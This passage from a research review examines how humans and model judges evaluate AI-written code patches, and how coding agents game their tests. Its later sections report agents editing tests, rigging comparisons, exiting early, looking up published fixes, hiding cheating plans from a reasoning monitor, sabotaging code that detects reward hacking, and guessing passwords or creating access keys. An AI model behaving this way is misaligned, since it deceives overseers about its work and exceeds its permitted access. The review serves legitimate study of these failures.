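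The researchers had sorted the patches by hand. They called a patch correct if it fixed the vulnerability and preserved the program's other behaviour, partially correct if it fixed the vulnerability but might break something else, and wrong if it drastically changed what the program did. The students sorted the same patches into the same categories. The percentages below come from adding up the verdicts that Papotti and colleagues list for each patch.

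| Researchers' classification | Students said wrong | Students said partially correct | Students said correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (17 patches) | 67% | 23% | 10% |
| Partially correct (10 patches) | 75% | 18% | 7% |
| Correct (7 patches) | 56% | 22% | 22% |

Papotti and colleagues report in their summary that students recognised 43% of the wrong patches, which does not match these counts. In both the summary and the counts, students called 10% to 11% of the wrong patches correct.

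Papotti and colleagues conclude that people recognise wrong patches more easily than correct ones, and that code review may therefore work well as a safeguard. The table supports the first claim, but students called most patches wrong whether or not they were, and a reviewer who rejected everything would recognise every wrong patch. If calling a patch correct counts as accepting it, the students had a true-positive rate of 22% and a false-positive rate of 10%, for a J of 0.12. If half the patches were correct, those the students called correct would be correct 68% of the time, and those they called wrong would be wrong 54% of the time, little better than chance.

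Some of the rejected patches were correct but looked suspicious. Three of the five patches for an endless loop in Apache Commons Compress, a library for reading compressed files, were correct, but more than half of the students called each of the three wrong. One student objected that these patches "just remove parts of the code", while another saw that the removed code served no purpose. Deleting code is often a bad repair, as GenProg's patches showed, so suspicion of deletions is generally reasonable, but here it led students to reject correct patches.

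Students also had to choose one patch to adopt for each vulnerability, even if they liked none of them. In total, 55% of the patches they adopted were wrong. That figure overstates their mistakes, because for two of the vulnerabilities every available patch was wrong. For the four vulnerabilities with at least one correct patch, choosing at random would have produced these results:

| Adopted patch | Random choice | Students |
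|---|---|---|
| Correct | 36% | 51% |
| Partially correct | 34% | 18% |
| Wrong | 30% | 31% |

The students adopted correct patches more often than if they had picked at random, but only because they avoided partially correct ones. They adopted wrong patches about as often as they would have at random.

SeqTrans accounts for much of this. It was the only tool in the experiment built specifically for security, and it bases its repairs on patterns in earlier fixes. Its patches made up about a fifth of those the students could choose from, but students chose them 36% of the time, before they knew which tool had written each patch. Only one of its seven patches was correct. Papotti and colleagues suggest that the students were responding to familiar patterns in the code. If so, the error was systematic, and a model could learn to trigger it by writing patches that resemble security fixes whether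 or not they remove the vulnerability.

These results come from students with little security experience, who judged the output of weak tools. Professionals may do better, though Papotti and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers struggled to pick the correct patch from several that had passed the tests, and spent much of their time searching for the context they needed.

### Whether reviewers are looking for security problems

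Papotti and colleagues told the students that each file contained a vulnerability, which reviewers ordinarily aren't told. According to Papotti and colleagues' summary, Braz and colleagues (2022) ran an online experiment with 150 developers to test how much the instructions matter. One group reviewed code with no special instructions, a second reviewed it from a security perspective, and a third did the same with a security checklist.

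Developers told to focus on security were more likely to find the vulnerability. Also giving them a checklist did not significantly improve the result. Some developers who were not told to focus on security had evidently missed a problem they were capable of finding. A similar effect appears when people write code. In experiments with 40 computer science students, also summarised by Papotti and colleagues, students whose instructions did not mention security failed to store passwords securely.

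A reviewer's false-positive rate therefore depends on what the reviewer is looking for, as well as on skill. An experiment that asks people whether a patch closes a known security hole may overestimate how often they would notice the same hole while checking that a new feature works. If reviewers seldom think about security unless asked, training on their approvals will reward insecure code that otherwise does its job well.

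### How labels change a verdict

After the students had chosen their patches, Papotti and colleagues told them that some patches came from a tool specialised in security. This was true for one group, but in the other group those patches came from a general-purpose tool. The students could then change their choices, and many switched to the patches with the security label.

Students who reconsidered their choices often did not end up with better patches. In the group with true information, students switched from one wrong patch to another 36 times, and from a correct patch to a wrong one 17 times. An accurate label could mislead them because SeqTrans was a security tool, but most of its patches were wrong. Papotti and colleagues attribute the switches to authority bias, the tendency to defer to a supposed expert.

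Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested a different label. They recruited 111 master's students and 14 professionals from three companies, and analysed 93 responses after excluding people who withheld consent or failed attention checks. For each of four real vulnerabilities in Java projects, participants chose between two patches that had passed the tests, then explained their choice.

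GPT-4o wrote one patch in each pair and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the other. After each choice, the researchers falsely told the participant that a person had written one of the patches and a language model the other. They attributed the chosen patch to the person in half of the rounds and to the model in the other half. The participant could then switch to the other patch. The researchers revealed the deception at the end.

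| | Switched after hearing that a person wrote the chosen patch | Switched after hearing that a model wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 10 of 158 (6.3%) | 30 of 158 (19.0%) |
| Professionals | 2 of 28 (7.1%) | 2 of 28 (7.1%) |
| All | 12 of 186 (6.5%) | 32 of 186 (17.2%) |

The 11-point gap means that the label determined roughly one choice in nine. No group had a second look without a label, so the experiment cannot show whether participants were avoiding the model's patch or became more confident in their choice when told a person had written it. Most of their written explanations (73%) did not mention who had written the patches. Some participants switched without mentioning the author, and they may have changed their minds only because they reread the code.

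Professionals switched equally often under both labels, but there were only 14 of them. They switched away from a supposed AI patch in 2 of 28 choices, so their true rate could plausibly be as high as 24%, which is above the rate for students. The professionals may have ignored the label, or they may have been as biased as the students.

This experiment measured preference rather than accuracy. The researchers had already checked by hand that every patch fixed its vulnerability and kept the original behaviour, so participants could not choose a wrong patch or switch to a worse one. The results don't show how often people accept insecure code or whether knowing who wrote a patch makes them more careful. A reviewer who distrusts AI patches might catch more bad ones, reject more good ones, or both. To measure this, researchers would need to repeat the experiment with some wrong patches.

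Labels do not always make people trust automation less. Papotti and colleagues describe one experiment in which 51 programmers considered human repairs more trustworthy than automatic ones, and another in which inexperienced developers thought the opposite. The label "security tool" attracted students in Amsterdam, while "language model" put off students in the later experiment. People's beliefs about the author seem to matter more than whether the author is a machine.

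Maintainers reviewed patches blind in METR's study, but in everyday work they often know who wrote a patch, so they may treat an AI patch differently from an identical human one. If a developer trains a model on their decisions, a penalty that applies equally to all of the model's patches will teach it little, because training compares its attempts with one another. Differences between patches that the model can control will affect what it learns more.

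### What reviewers like about a patch

Iannone and colleagues also asked participants to explain their first choices, before they had heard anything about the authors. Security came up in 45% of the explanations, ease of understanding in 36%, handling of errors and existing behaviour in 31%, and ease of maintenance in 20%. At the end, 86% of participants said that readability had strongly influenced them, and 82% said the same of the code's comments.

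Clear code and good comments help a reviewer check a patch, as the unreadable programs in the APPS experiment showed. But participants in the patch experiment never saw a wrong patch, so the experiment did not measure how often a reassuring comment on such a patch would have fooled them. When participants had to choose between clarity and security, they usually put security first. One preferred a patch for its stricter file name checks, even though it was harder to understand.

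Professionals mentioned security in only 27% of their explanations, compared with 49% for students, and were more likely to mention good coding practices. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have relied on the tests to show that the patches worked, and so focused on other qualities. With 14 people, this is only a possibility. If it is common, such reviewers' judgments of whether code works partly repeat the test results.

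### Giving reviewers a model's critique

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a language model could help reviewers catch more bugs. They used CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that they trained to write critiques of code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and then explained what they had changed, so the researchers knew at least one problem that a good critique should find.

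CriticGPT caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid to review code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of comparisons. CriticGPT also reported problems that did not exist. Teams of contractors and CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones.

A critique that points out a real bug can therefore stop a reviewer from approving a faulty patch (a false positive), while one that invents a bug may persuade the reviewer to reject a correct patch (a false negative). In this experiment, the person mainly filtered out false alarms rather than finding extra bugs. That result reflects the models of 2024, which were far weaker than current ones at both writing and criticising code.

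The inserted bugs also differ from the mistakes that remain after training. A contractor may try to make a planted bug subtle, but does not test it against thousands of verdicts the way reinforcement learning tests a model's mistakes. Wen and colleagues point out that most methods for helping human evaluators, including critiques, have not been tested on errors that mislead people. Programs like those in their APPS experiment, which are wrong but pass the checks people tend to make, would be a harder test of whether critiques help.

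## Experiments on language models as code reviewers

Training a coding agent can require judging millions of attempts, far more than people can review, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Models can also help human reviewers find bugs by writing critiques, as CriticGPT did, but a model judge approves or rejects patches on its own. A model judge is worth adding to a test suite only if it catches wrong patches that the tests accept, without rejecting too many good ones.

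### How closely model judges match people

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework for Reliable Patch Evaluation* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studied bugs that had been found by Google's sanitizers, which are tools that detect errors such as the use of uninitialised memory. A repair agent wrote 20 patches for each of 50 bugs, and 504 of them passed the test that reproduced the bug. A model judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, called 219 of those (43.5%) invalid.

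The judge applied a separate rubric to each bug. In 61% of its 219 rejections, the stated reason was that the patch broke a requirement in the rubric. These requirements could concern coding style or memory management, so a patch could be rejected even if it fixed the bug. Another 27% of the rejected patches treated a symptom rather than the cause, for example by suppressing the sanitizer's warning. The rest were incomplete or introduced new problems.

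To compare the judge with people, three of the researchers labelled a sample of 115 passing patches using the same rubrics, and settled their disagreements by discussion. The reported rates imply these counts:

| | People: valid | People: invalid |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: valid | 41 | 22 |
| Judge: invalid | 3 | 49 |

The judge accepted 93% of the valid patches and 31% of the invalid ones, for a J of 0.62. It rejected 45% of the sample, compared with 62% for the human reviewers. By the human reviewers' standard, 219 is probably too low.

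Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.57 overall. On the 81 patches where all three people had agreed from the start, kappa was 0.75 and the judge accepted 8 of 46 invalid patches. On the other 34 patches, it accepted 14 of 25 invalid ones. These results support earlier advice, cited in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), to report a judge's agreement separately for clear and disputed cases.

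People also need a shared standard to rate patches consistently. In an earlier trial by Shi and colleagues, three raters who each wrote their own rubric had an agreement (kappa) of 0.31 on 52 patches. Three new raters using common rubrics reached 0.66.

A model drafted the 50 rubrics for the main study from the bug report and the gold patch, and people then edited 44 of them. They mostly deleted needless requirements, including some that only a copy of the gold patch would meet. The judge accepted 66% of valid patches with the unedited drafts, compared with 93% with the final rubrics. A rubric written from the gold patch can therefore lead to valid patches being rejected, just as a test written from it can. Comparing the judge's decisions with people's shows only how well the judge applied these rubrics, since the people used them too.

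*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent at Meta that repairs code after a test fails. Engineers reviewed 244 of its patches and found 57 acceptable. Meta also calibrated a judge, a model based on Llama, to its engineers' opinions without writing a rubric for each bug. The judge's prompt contained instructions and ten examples each of acceptable and unacceptable patches. The researchers wanted to spare engineers from reading bad patches, so they revised the prompt several times to make the judge's rejections reliable.

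The judge rejected 72 of the 187 unacceptable patches and 11 of the 57 acceptable ones. The paper's results table appears to swap the two classes, so these figures follow the counts in the text. The judge's rejections were right 87% of the time, compared with 77% for random rejections. It also approved 61% of the unacceptable patches, and its J was 0.19. Keeping only the patches it approved would raise the share of acceptable patches from 23% to 29%.

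In three months of use at Meta, engineers merged 405 of the 1,589 patches that the agent published after they passed its checks, including the judge's. Maddila and colleagues had no comparison group without the judge, so the judge's effect on the merge rate is unknown.

### The same patch with different evidence

Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, tested whether weak models can review the work of a stronger one. GPT-5.4 made 154 attempts at SWE-bench tasks, and 101 of them failed the hidden tests. The most common fault, in 76 attempts, was an omission such as a missing branch or check. Six models, from the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 to GPT-4.1, reviewed the attempts and could answer "accept", "reject" or "uncertain". Each voted five times on each attempt, and the majority decided.

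In one task, django-11905, the issue asked Django to reject any value other than true or false in a certain kind of database query. GPT-5.4 added this check:

```python
if self.rhs not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError(...)
```

The check looks right, but Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so 1 still gets through. The agent had even written a test with the value 1, which would have exposed the mistake, but its attempts to run the test failed. The verdict of the Llama reviewer depended on what the researchers showed it:

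| Evidence shown | Verdict on this patch | Correct patches rejected with such evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Issue and patch only | Accept, 5–0 | Almost none |
| Organised but unverified notes | Reject, 5–0 | 75.5% |
| Result of the hidden tests | Reject, 5–0 | None |

The notes included a useful hint that the comparison "can be surprising for 0/1", along with warnings that the patch changed a test file and that the logs contained signs of failure. Similar warnings appeared on correct patches, so although the reviewer was right to reject this patch, it also rejected three quarters of the correct ones.

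The other reviewers had the same difficulty. The next table covers 122 attempts that Guo and colleagues set aside for the final comparison. For J, an uncertain verdict counts as an acceptance.

| Reviewer | Notes: wrong / good rejected | J | Test results: wrong / good rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% / 75% | −0.05 | 98% / 0% | 0.98 |
| Qwen-2.5 (32B) | 69% / 66% | 0.03 | 96% / 9% | 0.87 |
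| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% / 44% | −0.01 | 91% / 47% | 0.44 |
| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% / 41% | 0.10 | 100% / 0% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% / 19% | 0.09 | 90% / 0% | 0.90 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% / 62% | 0.07 | 100% / 0% | 1.00 |

With unverified notes, the reviewers differed in how readily they rejected attempts but could hardly tell good attempts from bad. Larger models were not consistently better. Part of the difficulty was noticing missing logic. On 15 patches from which the researchers had removed a piece of logic, Llama rejected 7% when it had only the notes and 100% once the researchers told it what was missing.

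The results with test evidence are an upper limit, because the same hidden tests determined which attempts counted as wrong. A reviewer only had to repeat the test outcome, but some failed to do so. For one correct PHP patch, all five Llama votes cited failed tests, although the evidence given to the model showed that the tests had passed. Guo and colleagues recommend letting a program act on decisive test results instead of asking a small model to interpret them.

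They also built a review process that works without the hidden tests. It rejects patches that are empty or introduce certain errors detectable without running the code. It then has a model write a test and keeps the test only if it fails on the original code, as a test for the missing behaviour should. The Llama reviewer handles the remaining cases. On 121 attempts, this process rejected 76% of the wrong ones and 66% of the good ones, for a J of 0.10. The Llama reviewer accounted for 19 of the 21 good patches rejected.

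The generated tests were more useful when they failed. A patch that failed one was wrong 82% of the time, compared with 74% for all attempts. Passing one meant little, since 30% of the patches that passed were correct, compared with 26% of all attempts.

### Tests added little, and reviewers found faults in the tests

In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, Farrag (2026) had six newer models review short Python and Java functions, some correct and some with planted bugs. The models had to give a verdict and, if they rejected a function, explain the fault and propose a fix. In one condition, they also saw what the function returned for each example in the requirement, which is evidence reviewers would have in practice.

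These results reduced the rejection of correct functions by 1.5 percentage points, from about 16% (95% confidence interval for the reduction: 0.4 to 2.7 points), and the acceptance of buggy functions by half a point, from under 1%. The effect was probably small because the reviewers could already read the examples and work through the code themselves. By contrast, the hidden tests in the experiment by Guo and colleagues gave reviewers information they lacked.

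Even that small benefit is uncertain, because many of the rejected functions were incorrect. Farrag checked the functions against the strongest public tests, but later found valid inputs on which 79 of the functions labeled correct failed. With corrected labels, the reviewers rejected only 5.9% of correct functions, and showing them the example results made no clear difference (a 0.4-point reduction, with an interval from a 1.4-point reduction to a 0.5-point increase).

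One task asked for the smallest number whose factorial is divisible by the input. For an input of 7, the supposedly correct function returned 6, but 6! is 720, which is not divisible by 7. The function had passed the three checks available for that task. One of the task's own examples was also wrong.

These corrections are evidence that reviewers can find faults that tests miss. Farrag examined all 135 supposedly correct functions that at least one reviewer had rejected. Of these, 38 were already known to be faulty, and Farrag confirmed faults in 39 more. For 29 of those 39, a reviewer that rejected the function had named the fault. Many were in Java translations, where large numbers could overflow, and 22 of the 39 failed only at such numeric limits. A maintainer might not care about some of these. Because the search concentrated on rejected functions, it does not show how many faults the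 reviewers overlooked.

The very low acceptance rate for planted bugs is less informative here because those functions failed their tests, so a project that ran the tests would have rejected them without a reviewer. To find out what a reviewer adds, researchers need wrong patches that pass the project's tests.

### Reviews that name the defect and approve the patch

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, used 90 patches of this kind, all for Django, that had passed SWE-bench Verified. The researchers classified 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, mainly using the stronger tests from *SWE-ABS*. Three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before answering. The reviewers could read the repository, run code and write their own tests, but could not access the internet.

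| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted: low effort | Medium | High | Correct patches rejected, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67% | 47% | 45% | 2 at each setting |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 65% | 60% | 49% | 2 to 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 78% | 64% | 51% | 2 to 7 |

More effort helped, but every setting let through at least 45% of the wrong patches. The reviewer had often seen the problem in a patch it approved, which a record of the verdict alone would miss. Of the 290 approvals of wrong patches across all settings, 111 came with written feedback that named the defect that made the patch wrong, and another 64 came with feedback that named part of it.

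Shen and colleagues cannot say why the reviewers approved these patches. The instructions allowed reviewers to reject a patch only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that mattered. A reviewer may have underestimated the defect or reasonably concluded that the issue didn't cover it. A model that later classified the wrong patches judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for 6 of them, did not require it for 32, and was unclear for 14. The other three had no failing test to assess. At high effort, Opus accepted 1 of the 6 and 17 of the 32, so some of its apparent mistakes may have been correct decisions.

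Both results depend on classifications by Claude models, which are from the same family as the reviewers. No person validated the classifications of what the reviews named, and the researchers say a person should redo the classifications of what the issues required. The three researchers did check the patches' labels, dividing the 90 patches among themselves and changing 11 labels, but only after the Opus reviews were complete.

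Remembering the original fix did not seem to help reviewers. Given only the issue text, Opus could reproduce about two thirds of the changed lines in the official fixes, excluding lines that appeared in the issue. Claude models, again acting as coders, flagged reviews that relied on memory of the fix. Those reviews accepted 71% of wrong patches, compared with 46% for the others. Reviewers may approve a patch because it resembles the fix they remember, but well-known issues may also be harder to review, so the difference does not establish that relying on memory caused the errors.

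### Do model reviewers share the tests' blind spots?

Model reviewers can catch errors that tests miss. All the patches in the Django experiment had passed the original tests, but Opus at high effort rejected 30 of the 55 wrong patches and 2 of the 35 correct ones, for a J of 0.49.

The stronger tests reject about one in six of the agent patches that pass the original Django tests, which leaves 83% correct. At that rate, 91% of the passing patches that Opus approves would be correct, and 66% of those it rejects would be wrong. Across all three models, 27 rejections were of patches counted as correct. According to the model coders, 18 of these, including some by Opus, pointed to a real defect that the official fix shares.

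The remaining errors suggest that reviewers and tests tend to miss some of the same bugs. Reviewers in Farrag's experiment accepted about 1% of bugs that tests catch, while those in the Django experiment accepted at least 45% of wrong patches that tests miss. But the first group reviewed short functions and the second reviewed changes to a large project, so the difference doesn't measure how far the errors overlap. Measuring that would require the same reviewer to judge comparable wrong patches, some that passed the original tests and some that failed them.

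A judge's reliability may also change with the agent whose code it reviews. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) had three models judge patches by 35 coding agents for 250 SWE-bench Verified issues, showing them only the issue and the patch. The judges accepted patches that failed the tests more often when they came from stronger agents, even after Li allowed for differences between tasks. In a follow-up with eight other agent configurations, false acceptance rose almost in step with the agents' success rates, and J fell. Stronger agents may write more convincing mistakes. More of their failed patches may also be correct but wrongly rejected by the tests, which Li has not yet checked by having people review the patches.

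A judge's error rates measured on one version of an agent may not apply to the next. When Li used the error rates from an older version to correct its successor's score, the average error in comparing the two versions rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. A model also changes during training, so a judge calibrated at the start may need checking again later.

Rejections are easier to check than approvals. Of the 232 rejections that Shen and colleagues analysed, 216 included an input and its output, or a command the reviewer had run and its result. A developer can run the same input or command and, if the result confirms a defect the issue covers, add the case to the test suite.

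## Agents that game their tests

Coding agents sometimes pass their tests by exploiting the tests, the grading software or a stray copy of the answer instead of doing the task. A reviewer who finds a fault in a patch usually assumes that its author tried to do the task.

A wrong patch passes by luck if the agent attempted the task, made a mistake, and the tests missed it. In the bill-splitting example, the Lump patch passes by luck if the agent never considered a large group. The patch that hard-codes the answer for 1000 cents and three people passes by gaming. The two cases differ in what the agent did, which reviewers can often check in a record of its commands and edits without deciding whether a model has intentions.

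When an incorrect patch passes by luck, the gap in the tests is usually specific to one task. A method of gaming tests can work on hundreds of tasks, so training can reinforce it until an agent that rarely used it does so regularly.

Gaming can even produce a correct patch. An agent that finds the project's published fix and copies it submits code that a maintainer has already approved. When that patch passes the tests, the result is not a false positive. But rewarding it trains the model to search for answers, and the score no longer measures whether the model can fix bugs.

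### Ways of gaming a test

Researchers have seen agents do the following:

- change or delete the tests;
- special-case the inputs that the tests use;
- rig the comparison, for example with a value that counts as equal to anything;
- end the run early, so that the grader records a success before the tests have finished;
- look up the answer on the web, in the project's history or elsewhere on the machine.

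Hiding the tests rules out most direct attacks on them, but it doesn't stop an agent from looking up the fix. In everyday work the tests usually sit in the repository, where an agent can read and edit them.

### Tasks that an honest agent cannot pass

When an agent passes the tests on an ordinary task, the result doesn't show whether it solved the task or gamed the tests. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this ambiguity by making the tests contradict the written task. A language model alters the tests in one of two ways. In the "one-off" version, it makes one expected value wrong, so that a function that should return 2 has to return 3. In the "conflicting" version, it keeps the correct check and adds a contradictory copy, so that the same call has to return both 2 and 3.

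They made both versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 hard contest-style problems from LiveCodeBench. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded any altered tests that the original human fix or an empty patch could still pass. Agents could read and edit the tests and had up to ten submissions, with feedback after each failure. They told the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task, so an agent that follows these instructions scores zero.

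GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 passed 49%, while the average for all eight models was 38%. Models gamed the tests much less on the contest problems, where GPT-5 passed 2.9% of the one-off versions. More capable models generally gamed the tests more often, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 did so less than the older Sonnet 3.7.

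The models also gamed the tests in different ways. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of their passes. GPT-5 and o3 also special-cased inputs, rigged comparisons and wrote code that returned a different answer when called again.

Instructions and access made a large difference:

| Change | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions, contest problems | GPT-5: 92% to 1%; o3: over 85% to 33% |
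| Strict instead of loose instructions, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5: 66% to 54%; Claude Opus 4.1: 55% to 50% |
| Option to stop and ask for a human, SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5: 54% to 9%; o3: 49% to 12% |
| One submission instead of ten, SWE-bench tasks | Average: 38% to 33% |
| Hidden tests, SWE-bench tasks | Near zero |

Hiding the tests also lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only avoided most of that loss and stopped agents from editing them, though agents could still special-case the test inputs. Read-only access helped most with Claude Opus 4.1. The option to ask for a human had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1 than on the OpenAI models.

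The loosest instructions told the agent to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible, so some of the 92% reflects an agent obeying one instruction at the expense of the other. The one-off tasks have a similar weakness. Real tests often check for behavior that the issue never mentions, as the audits of SWE-bench found, so a model trained on such tasks has had good reason to follow the test over the issue. The conflicting tasks are clearer evidence, because their tests require one call to return two different answers, which no reading of the issue allows.

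These rates come from tasks that agents cannot pass honestly, so they don't show how often agents game solvable tasks. They also come from 2025 models. Anthropic tests its models on its own set of impossible coding problems, and *Reward Hacking*, a set of notes on the company's April 2026 system card, gives hacking rates of 45.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 37.5% for the newer Claude Mythos Preview. When the models were told not to use such hacks, the rates fell to 37.5% and 20.0%.

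### Looking up the published fix

Benchmarks such as SWE-bench use bugs that projects have already fixed, so the answer is often online or in leftover project history. To find out how often agents use it, Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, describes an audit at Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool. An auditing agent read 731 records of Claude Opus 4.8 working at maximum effort on SWE-bench Pro, without knowing which runs had passed. In 63% of the successful runs, Opus had retrieved the fix. It usually found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web, and sometimes it found the future fix in the history supplied with the task. (SWE-bench has since removed that history, but Cursor was using older copies.)

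Cursor then deleted the history and blocked the internet, except for package downloads. The score for Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), a corrected version of the same benchmark, closed the leaks, and one leading model's score fell by 21.48 points.

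Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Shortcutting the Fix*, told models not to take shortcuts instead of blocking the shortcuts. They ran three open models on SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300 tasks in nine programming languages, first with the usual instructions and then with an added instruction to work out the solution independently. The table shows their results for runs with internet access, alongside Cursor's result for Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro.

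| Model | Tasks solved with a shortcut | Score with shortcuts available | Score with shortcuts blocked or forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | about 55% | 87.1% | 73.0% (blocked) |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.7% | 80.6% | 73.4% (forbidden) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 63.9% | 87.7% | 75.3% (forbidden) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 72.1% | 89.6% | 76.9% (forbidden) |

If every task solved with a shortcut counted as a failure, Opus would score 32% and Qwen about 18%. Both scored far higher without shortcuts, so they could have solved most of those tasks anyway. Rerunning the tasks without the shortcut therefore gives a better estimate of how much cheating inflates a score than the share of runs with cheating does.

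Unfair tests may explain part of the remaining drop. If a hidden test requires an error message or a function name that the instructions never give, copying the original fix is the surest way to pass. The audits found many such tests in SWE-Bench Pro, so Opus may have lost some of its points on tasks that a good programmer would also fail without seeing the original fix.

With the added instruction, agents tried to use a shortcut in 10% to 14% of runs, down from between 61% and 90%. Blocking the internet instead barely changed how often they tried, although fewer attempts succeeded. On DeepSWE, a benchmark of newly written tasks, agents tried shortcuts in 55% to 89% of runs under the usual instructions but seldom gained from them. Forbidding shortcuts there changed scores by −5.6 to +4.7 points.

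The same three language models that produced these runs also judged them, by majority vote. When people checked a sample of Qwen's runs, they agreed with the panel on 87.8% of verdicts about attempts and 82.3% of verdicts about successes. The rates also depend on what counts as a shortcut. Ludwig and colleagues include writing a fix from memory of the training data, and the usual instructions did not forbid any of these shortcuts. A programmer at work who found a published fix would be right to use it.

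### Searching when there is nothing to find

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) studied what agents do when the answer cannot leak. Nine models each made three attempts at 20 tasks from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. The agents could read the code but not change it. Gui blocked the network and removed all later version history. Since cheating could not raise a score, the study measures how often agents try it.

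Gui identified the attempts from the commands in each run's record and sorted them into three levels of severity. At the lowest level, an agent looks for later versions of the code through ordinary version control or online. At the middle level, it searches the version-control system's internal storage for deleted material. At the highest level, it searches the rest of the machine for a newer copy of the source or the hidden tests. Gui counted recalling a fix from training as honest work, but Ludwig and colleagues did not.

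Eight of the nine models made such attempts. Two MiniMax models each did so in nine of the ten FFmpeg and LLVM tasks. Kimi K2.7 Code and Claude Opus 4.8 were flagged for only one of the ten, the same build failure, where inspecting the installed packages is a normal part of the job. In one run, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reasoned that it was probably in a benchmark and that the real fix might still be stored somewhere. It searched the project's history, the network and the machine's package caches, found nothing, and then wrote its own plan.

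Some of the commands are ambiguous. Listing installed libraries, for example, falls under the most severe level, although programmers do it for ordinary reasons. The tables record whether a behaviour appeared in any of three runs, so they don't give a rate per run.

Gui concluded from Claude Opus 4.8's clean result that Anthropic had resolved earlier problems of this kind. But Cursor found the same model retrieving fixes in most of its successful runs. Gui's agents were planning a change rather than making one, whereas Cursor ran the model at maximum effort with web access. Jain also notes that attempts became more common when the model was told to keep working without stopping. A model's rate in one setup can evidently be a poor guide to its rate in another.

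Gui's study found more attempts on harder tasks, whereas agents in *ImpossibleBench* gamed the tests more often when the original task was easy. These results are compatible because an agent may start searching for the answer when its own work stalls, but rigging a test in a large project requires understanding the code, which is easier in a simple task.

Gui argues that models learned to search in training environments that leaked answers. The study didn't train any models, so it cannot confirm this, but AI developers have described similar cases in their own training.

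### What developers saw during training

Developers have reported reward hacking when using reinforcement learning to train models on programming, according to NIST, the US standards agency. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) describes a training run at OpenAI in which a reasoning model discovered two ways to avoid its tests. It could end the program early with a success signal or make the testing software skip the checks. Both methods worked in many tasks, and training spread them to nearly all the environments where they were possible.

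The reasoning the model wrote before acting often included an explicit plan to get around the tests. Baker and colleagues used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to look for cheating. GPT-4o caught 95% of these hacks when it could read the reasoning, and 60% when it saw only the actions and outputs.

Baker and colleagues then tried subtracting reward whenever the monitor found cheating in the reasoning. A little of this training helped, but with more, the model continued to game the tests and stopped mentioning its plans, so the monitor no longer noticed. The monitor had become another check that the model could pass without doing the task, and the training had removed the best evidence of what the model was doing. They therefore advise against applying strong training pressure directly to a model's reasoning.

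*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) examines whether learning to game tests leads a model to misbehave in other ways. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real coding environments from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same time, it began to misbehave in evaluations unrelated to passing unit tests. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage that code in 12% of runs.

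Ordinary safety training, based on human ratings of chat-like conversations, made the model behave well in similar conversations, but much of its misbehaviour in agentic tasks remained. Three measures worked better: preventing the cheating, making the safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. With the last measure, called inoculation prompting, the model still cheated on nearly every task, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75% to 90%. A plausible explanation is that the model no longer learned to associate cheating with breaking rules in general.

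The experiment shows that learning to game tests can cause wider harm. It doesn't measure how often this happens in practice, because the researchers taught the model about the hacks and chose environments that allowed them.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, describes an unplanned case. Some training tasks asked the model to use a computer through its graphical interface but showed a login screen without supplying a password. The model earned rewards by guessing common passwords or, in extreme cases, by creating its own access keys. Anthropic then tested for the behaviour in new environments. Every production Claude model tried to guess the login in every run, and Mythos 5.1 attempted more serious hacks in around 20% of runs.

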